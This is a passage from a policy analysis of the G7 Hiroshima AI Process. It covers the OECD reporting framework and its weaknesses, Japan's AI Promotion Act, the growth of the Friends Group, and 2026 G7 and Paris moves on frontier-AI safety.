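Japan has gone furthest down the second route, since its AI Guidelines for Business contain the Guiding Principles. Elsewhere the prospects have worsened. Canada's AI bill, which the two authors saw as an opening for the Code, lapsed in January 2025, and in the same month President Trump revoked the executive order on which much of their American case rested. In Europe the link is looser. An organisation can tick a box in version 2.0 of the OECD's form to show that it follows the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but the OECD warns that taking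 part does not amount to compliance with any other framework. A company can reuse its text from the form, but it must still satisfy the European regulator separately.

Critics also complain that the Code's wording is too general, and on this point Habuka and Socol de la Osa agree, writing that it "lacks specificity to serve as useful material guidance". The Code does not define which systems count as advanced, whether by the computing power used in training, the data or some other measure. The need for flexibility partly justifies this, because a precise definition would probably have conflicted with some jurisdiction's law. The loose wording let the OECD add questions about AI agents in 2026 while keeping the same eleven actions. But it also allows a careless developer to claim to have taken "appropriate measures" as easily as a careful one.

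The need for flexibility does much less to justify the lack of outside checks. Two countries with different laws on testing may still both want to know whether a test took place. Bogen and colleagues found that most answers in the first round were general and hard to verify. Organisations seldom separated what they were already doing from what they planned, and they described red-teaming without giving error rates or test scores. The OECD would need more staff and access to confidential material to check such claims, and some companies might stop reporting. The best available compromise seems to be a less demanding step that Bogen and colleagues recommend, which is for each report to make clear whether an independent auditor has reviewed any of it, when, and with what result.

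The reports are also hard to compare. In the first round, they ranged from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described practices across the whole company, ten also gave details of particular models, and one focused on models. A third of the reports relied heavily on links. Bogen and colleagues found it paradoxical that some of the companies with the most to report, and under the most public scrutiny, gave the least detail in the reports themselves.

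An open format helped a three-person consultancy and a maker of frontier models take part in the same exercise. But different national laws do not require different reporting formats, and the OECD accepted this when it introduced tick-boxes. Readers of the new reports can count how many developers use independent red teams, though a tick doesn't show how good those teams are. Companies may not want much more comparison than this. University of Tokyo researchers who interviewed 11 of the participants heard objections to scoring or ranking reports.

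### What has become of the proposals

Habuka and Socol de la Osa also proposed many improvements to the Code. The OECD has since adopted several of them in the questionnaire, which is easier to change than a text agreed by G7 governments.

| Proposal | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| A standard format for transparency reports | Adopted through the reporting framework, and tightened in version 2.0 |
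| A role for deployers and users as well as developers | Adopted for deployers in the questionnaire; the Code is still for developers |
| Shared definitions | Partly adopted: version 2.0 defines roles and AI agents, but not "advanced" systems |
| Common risk categories | Partly adopted: organisations describe their own thresholds |
| Links to established risk-management standards | Adopted as tick-boxes for international and American standards |
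| A common format for reporting incidents | Not adopted: organisations state whether, how and with whom they share information |
| Certification and regular audits | Not adopted: the OECD states that a listing certifies nothing |
| Redress for people whom AI systems harm | Not adopted, apart from a question about contact points for copyright holders |
| Limits on governments' own use of AI | No sign of adoption |

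The two authors cannot take all the credit for the adopted items, because the G7 had already promised monitoring tools in the Code before they wrote. Governments and companies have accepted proposals that make it easier to describe what a developer does, but not those that would let an outsider judge a developer or give an injured person a claim against it. Limits on state use are missing too, the problem JIIA's Yuichi Yoshida raised about surveillance equipment.

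### How Japan's AI Promotion Act could use the reports

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025, and it was fully in force by September. The Act created an AI strategy headquarters under the prime minister and contains no fines. The governing Liberal Democratic Party had considered stricter rules. According to Habuka and Socol de la Osa, a party paper of February 2024 would have required developers of the most powerful models to take seven measures, including outside checks for vulnerabilities.

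Under the Act, the government must write guidelines in line with international norms and collect information on how organisations develop and use AI. It must also study cases where improper use has harmed people's rights, and give businesses guidance and advice based on what it learns. Businesses must cooperate, but the Act sets no penalty for refusing.

The company reports could help with each of these tasks. Officials drafting guidelines could see from the version 2.0 answers which precautions most developers already take, and treat those as the expected minimum. After an incident, such as a chatbot revealing the personal data of Japanese users, the ministry in charge could look up what the developer had published about protecting privacy, ask whether those measures were working at the time, and base its advice on any difference between the published measures and what happened in practice.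 The developer has attested to its answers, so a false one would be embarrassing and could lead to its removal from the OECD's list.

This would work for foreign companies as well as Japanese ones, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft all reported in 2026. It would not work for a developer that has never filed a report. Nobody has verified the answers, so officials should use them to decide what to ask, not as proof of what a company did.

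Public purchasing gives Japan a stronger way to influence companies. Bogen and colleagues suggest that governments that support the Process could count a good report in a supplier's favour when they award contracts. Japan could do this without amending the Act, and it would give companies a commercial reason to report and keep their reports up to date.

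## The Friends Group and the work of the OECD, GPAI and the UN

Japan launched the Friends Group to gain the support of governments that had not helped write the rules. Prime Minister Kishida announced it in May 2024 at the OECD's annual meeting of ministers. Its first members were 49 countries and regions. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, joined the event online.

### What the members commit to

Governments take on almost no obligations by joining the Friends Group. On the group's membership page, *Supporters*, Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications defines it as "a voluntary framework of countries supporting the spirit of the Hiroshima AI Process". That definition includes no duty to change laws or make companies report. The ministry's slides for a Japanese study group on AI governance, *国際動向報告（広島AIプロセス等）* (2025), list the Friends Group's activities as exchanging information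 on AI policy and industry, sharing knowledge about the Process, and talking with companies and academics.

A parallel Partners' Community takes in companies, charities and international organisations. It began in February 2025 with 16 members and also imposes no obligations, financial or otherwise. Both groups have grown quickly:

| Date | Friends Group (countries and regions) | Partners' Community (organisations) |
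|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 49 | not yet founded |
| October 2025 | 58 | 26 |
| November 2025 | 59 | 30 |
| March 2026 | 66 | 38 |
| August 2026 | 70 | 52 (in October) |

Malaysia, Indonesia and Egypt joined the Friends Group in 2025, according to the ministry's *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners' Community* (2025). In August 2026, the group had 70 members, consisting of 69 countries and the European Union.

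The Friends Group had 59 members in November 2025, but it was less global than that total suggests. The European Union and its member states made up 28 of them. Africa had three members (Egypt, Kenya and Nigeria), India was the only member from South Asia, and the United Arab Emirates was the only Arab Gulf state. China, Russia, Brazil, South Africa and Saudi Arabia were not members. Of the five countries that JIIA's Masafumi Ishii had named as possible permanent partners for the G7, only India and Indonesia were in the group.

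Japan has been most successful at recruiting members in South-East Asia, where eight countries have joined the Friends Group. It is also courting some non-members. Brazil attended the group's March 2026 meeting as an observer, and in the same week Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs hosted AI officials from Brazil, the Philippines and five other countries on a study visit.

### What the meetings have done

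The group first met in person in Tokyo on 27 and 28 February 2025. About 40 countries and regions sent representatives, mostly senior officials. Japan wanted to teach officials from developing countries about AI policy and to get more developers to file reports with the OECD. It has made little progress on the second aim beyond the richer members. By the end of November 2026, organisations from only 11 countries had reported, so most members had no reporting organisations. Joining the group does not make a country's companies eligible to report.

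The OECD and the World Bank co-hosted the second meeting on 15 and 16 March 2026. The ministry's *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process* (2026) reports 190 participants from 34 of the 66 members and from Brazil. Nine countries sent someone of ministerial rank, and Japan was the only G7 country among them. The World Bank announced an AI academy to train people in poorer countries, which may be more useful to those countries than the Guiding Principles.

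Members also produced an Action Plan for the following year. In *「広島AIプロセス・フレンズグループ アクションプラン2026」の概要*, an outline of the plan, the ministry names who is to do what:

- The OECD, the Japanese ministry and Thailand's foreign ministry run workshops on the OECD's AI principles and the reporting framework.
- Egypt, Singapore and a long list of partners, among them Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, share information on governance and transparency through seminars and a website.
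- Japan, Singapore and a South Korean school, Fayston Preparatory, study how the reporting framework fits with national rules.

The third task could save companies work if the study gets as far as matching one country's questions to the OECD's. But all of it is voluntary, and the plan draws on only three governments besides Japan's for these three tasks.

### Who does what

The G7 decides what the Process is for, and its priorities change with which country holds the presidency. Italy used its 2024 presidency to design the reporting framework. At the 2025 summit in Canada, the leaders mentioned the Process mainly as a way to build trust so that small businesses would adopt AI. France shifted the focus to security in 2026. The United States takes over the presidency in 2027.

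The OECD supplies the staff and expertise. Besides running the questionnaire, it is writing a policy toolkit for emerging and developing economies that want to apply its AI principles, and Japan co-hosts workshops on the toolkit with South-East Asian countries. At their December 2025 meeting, the G7 industry and digital ministers named the OECD a "knowledge partner" (G7, 2025), which advises them but does not vote.

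GPAI contributes projects and a wider set of experts. It has joined its work to the OECD's, and the two held their meetings together in Paris in November 2025. Members chose South Korea and Singapore to chair GPAI in 2026, and South Korea also chairs the OECD's working party on AI governance. Neither country belongs to the G7, so these roles are one way Friends Group members have some say over how the Process runs.

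GPAI has expert centres in Japan, France and Canada. The Tokyo centre is working with OECD staff on a survey of AI agents, partly to define the term, and plans a project with South-East Asian researchers on AI that works across many languages and cultures. In May 2025 the centre brought more than 150 experts from about 40 countries to a workshop. The experts concluded, among other things, that governments should make their frameworks fit together in practice so that companies do not face extra costs.

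Unlike these bodies, the UN includes nearly every country in the world. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted its first resolution on safe and trustworthy AI by consensus, with 123 co-sponsors that included the G7 countries and China. A second resolution that July, on helping poorer countries build skills and capacity, had 145 co-sponsors. In August 2025 the Assembly agreed the terms for two standing bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is to give governments a common body of evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance is to give them a place to discuss policy.

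JIIA judged the outlook for UN rules on generative AI "not bright" a month before the first resolution. That still looks right as far as rules are concerned, because General Assembly resolutions are not binding and these two are far less specific than the Code of Conduct. But the UN has agreed on more, and faster, than JIIA's assessment suggested.

Japan presents these efforts as parts of one policy. In September 2025, Takeshi Akahori, a senior foreign ministry official, spoke at a UN Security Council debate on AI and international peace. In *Statement by Mr. AKAHORI Takeshi, Senior Deputy Minister for Foreign Affairs*, Akahori (2025) first addressed the need for international governance and offered the Process as Japan's contribution. He then discussed helping developing countries use and govern AI. On military AI, he warned of misuse and unintended escalation and called for a common understanding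 of what the technology can do.

The last step is the weakest, because the G7 wrote the Code for developers of general-purpose systems and included no rules for armed forces. Akahori also told the Council that the reporting framework exists "to verify the implementation status of companies". The OECD does not check the companies' answers, so "verify" is too strong, and a diplomat from a country outside the Process could easily conclude that someone inspects these companies.

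### Whether a small group should write the rules

Ayako Takemi, a University of Tokyo researcher who has advised the Japanese government, argues in the conference talk *Cultivating Cooperation through Sustained Dialogue* for starting small, since summit declarations alone rarely lead to lasting cooperation. The G7 surveyed risks before it wrote principles and used feedback from companies to improve the reporting form, while participation expanded to the Friends Group and to officials from Brazil and South-East Asia. Takemi believes this gradual work gave the participants a shared vocabulary and comparable practices.

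The claim about vocabulary is convincing. Governments that disagreed about regulation settled on a common text, and dozens of others now refer to it. The claim about "comparable practices" is harder to accept because Bogen and colleagues found the first company reports difficult to compare. Takemi's other evidence is mostly about meetings. A Cambodian official could raise a concern at a three-hour discussion in Tokyo, but the G7 had finished the text long before.

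Masaaki Taira, a member of Japan's parliament who sent a video message to the first Friends Group meeting as digital minister, takes the opposite view on who must take part. In June 2026, no longer digital minister, Taira told a conference near Tokyo that international governance of AI must include China. According to the summary of the speech in Boston Global Forum's *From Hiroshima to the AI Age* (2026), Taira named four dangers that no country can manage alone: cyberattacks, biological weapons, AI systems that evolve by themselves, and loss of human control. Taira argued that if Western countries tighten their rules while others press on, the world becomes less balanced and no safer. Taira's model was the way states learned to manage nuclear weapons.

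In its 2024 report *Governing AI for Humanity*, the UN's High-Level Advisory Body on AI examined seven prominent governance initiatives outside the UN, including the G7's. It found that 118 countries, most of them in the Global South, had taken part in none. People in those countries will use AI systems, and sometimes be harmed by them, under rules that other governments chose.

China's absence does little harm if the rules are meant to give a company similar paperwork in Tokyo, Toronto and Paris. It matters more if they are meant to stop someone from using a model to build a biological weapon, because a careless developer in any country endangers people everywhere, and Chinese developers cannot file a report under the present scheme. In 2023 the Process was mostly about the first kind of problem. The G7 has since moved toward the second, which makes Taira's objection stronger now than it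 would have been at Hiroshima.

Taira's remedy faces a problem raised at JIIA's seminar with UN disarmament researchers: rivals do not yet share the kind of urgency about AI that once made arms control possible. Taira's warning about imbalance also does not apply very well to the Process, which is not binding, and fits the European Union's AI Act better.

There is also a trade-off between how many countries join an agreement and how much it demands of them. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which does bind the states that ratify it, had been signed by 16 countries, including Japan, and the European Union by late 2025. The Friends Group had 59 members at that point, and so many would probably not have joined if membership had required more of them.

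At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, China was among 62 countries and regions that supported a statement that took existing efforts, including the Process, as its starting point. The United States and Britain, which had both helped to write the Hiroshima rules, declined to sign it. China's support is one sign that it might accept the Process if it were included in some forum.

### The G7 turns to the most capable models

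In Paris on 29 May 2026, the G7 (2026) digital ministers commended the revised reporting framework and welcomed the Friends Group's expansion among developing countries. They also promised talks on making methods of assessing AI risk easier to compare. At the Evian summit in June, the leaders agreed to coordinate more closely on advanced AI and discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" outside the United States access to the strongest American models, as iTnews reported in *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. The Process has no part in that scheme.

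The ministers met again online on 20 October to discuss the security of "frontier" models, the most capable ones. *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026) describes the chair's statement that followed, based on the communications ministry's provisional translation. The ministers worried about cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and unintended behaviour that could lead to loss of control. They wanted G7 members to coordinate how they share information on risks and incidents, and they stressed the G7's "unique role" in coordinating like-minded countries.

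The ministers at this meeting did build on the Process, taking it as one of two foundations alongside their own May declaration. They listed the reporting framework among the existing tools worth using, together with the standards bodies and an international network of AI testing institutes. Japan's communications minister, Hisayuki Fujii, called the Process a common base for AI governance and offered the Friends Group as a channel for spreading G7 values. 春夏冬 sees a gain for Japan here, because a new institution would have reopened the argument over who designs it. However, the article slightly overstates the May declaration when it says the ministers recognised the Process as an important platform, since the English text describes only the reporting framework that way.

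Two details count against Fujii's hopes for the Friends Group. The ministers raised the option of a dedicated high-level group to link their work on technology, cybersecurity, finance and foreign policy, which would put the most urgent decisions in a new body inside the G7. They also invited Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea, four of which belong to the Friends Group, only to the part of the meeting on protecting children online. Only the G7 and the OECD were present for the discussion of dangerous AI.

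In September, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, talked to G7 counterparts about a more ambitious idea, an international "technology stability board" that would evaluate models before their release, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). The prime minister, Mark Carney, compared it to the Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks in the world's banking system. The board would carry out checks that the OECD does not, and Solomon presented it as a new organisation rather than an extension of the Process.

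### Seoul in October, Paris in November

Japan and South Korea held their second round of AI talks in Seoul on 21 October, the day after the G7 ministers met. *日韓、AI協議の2回目をソウルで開催 総務・経産・文科などの関係者も出席* (春夏冬, 2026), which draws on the foreign ministry's release, reports that the Process was on the agenda under governance, along with frontier AI and cooperation with third countries. The first round, in February, was a meeting of diplomats, but the ministries for technology, industry and education also took part in the second.

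The talks give the Process modest support. South Korea belongs to the Friends Group, and its two chairs at GPAI and the OECD make it a useful ally for Japan. The two sides said they would keep meeting but announced no joint project. Their AI safety institutes have cooperated more concretely. They held their first joint workshop earlier that month, where 30 specialists compared methods for testing models in several languages.

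On 9 November, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi spoke by video to a meeting on AI security that the French government hosted. She said that advanced AI brings new dangers, such as cyberattacks and loss of control, that cross borders and call for international cooperation, as Jiji Press reported in *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting* (2026). Jiji's short account does not mention the Process, but it does mention Japan's plan to host an AI summit soon. The Prime Minister's Office likewise reports in *人工知能戦略本部* (2026) that in July Takaichi told the minister for AI strategy to arrange one.

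The meeting produced a declaration, which Takaichi did not sign, according to Ziegler (2026) in *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu*. Japan is missing from the list of signatories in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), as are the United States, Britain, Germany and Italy. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed on the day, as did ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Japan's Sakana AI. The claim in Ziegler's headline that Takaichi refused "international rules" is too strong, because the declaration is political and remains open to new signatures.

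The signatories list the Process first among the earlier efforts they credit, but their commitments go well beyond it. They promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models, results published in a standard format, and strict compliance with safety standards, overseen by national authorities and independent evaluators.

Takaichi's reasons for not signing are unclear. She may have objected to the language on compliance, which would fit Japan's preference for soft law, but in July she had called for a review of the AI Promotion Act and related rules so that the government can evaluate powerful models itself. Japan may want to avoid committing itself before its own summit. About 90 governments, including China's, attended the 2025 summit in Paris. If Japan invites as widely, it could present the Hiroshima rules to countries that the Friends Group has not reached.
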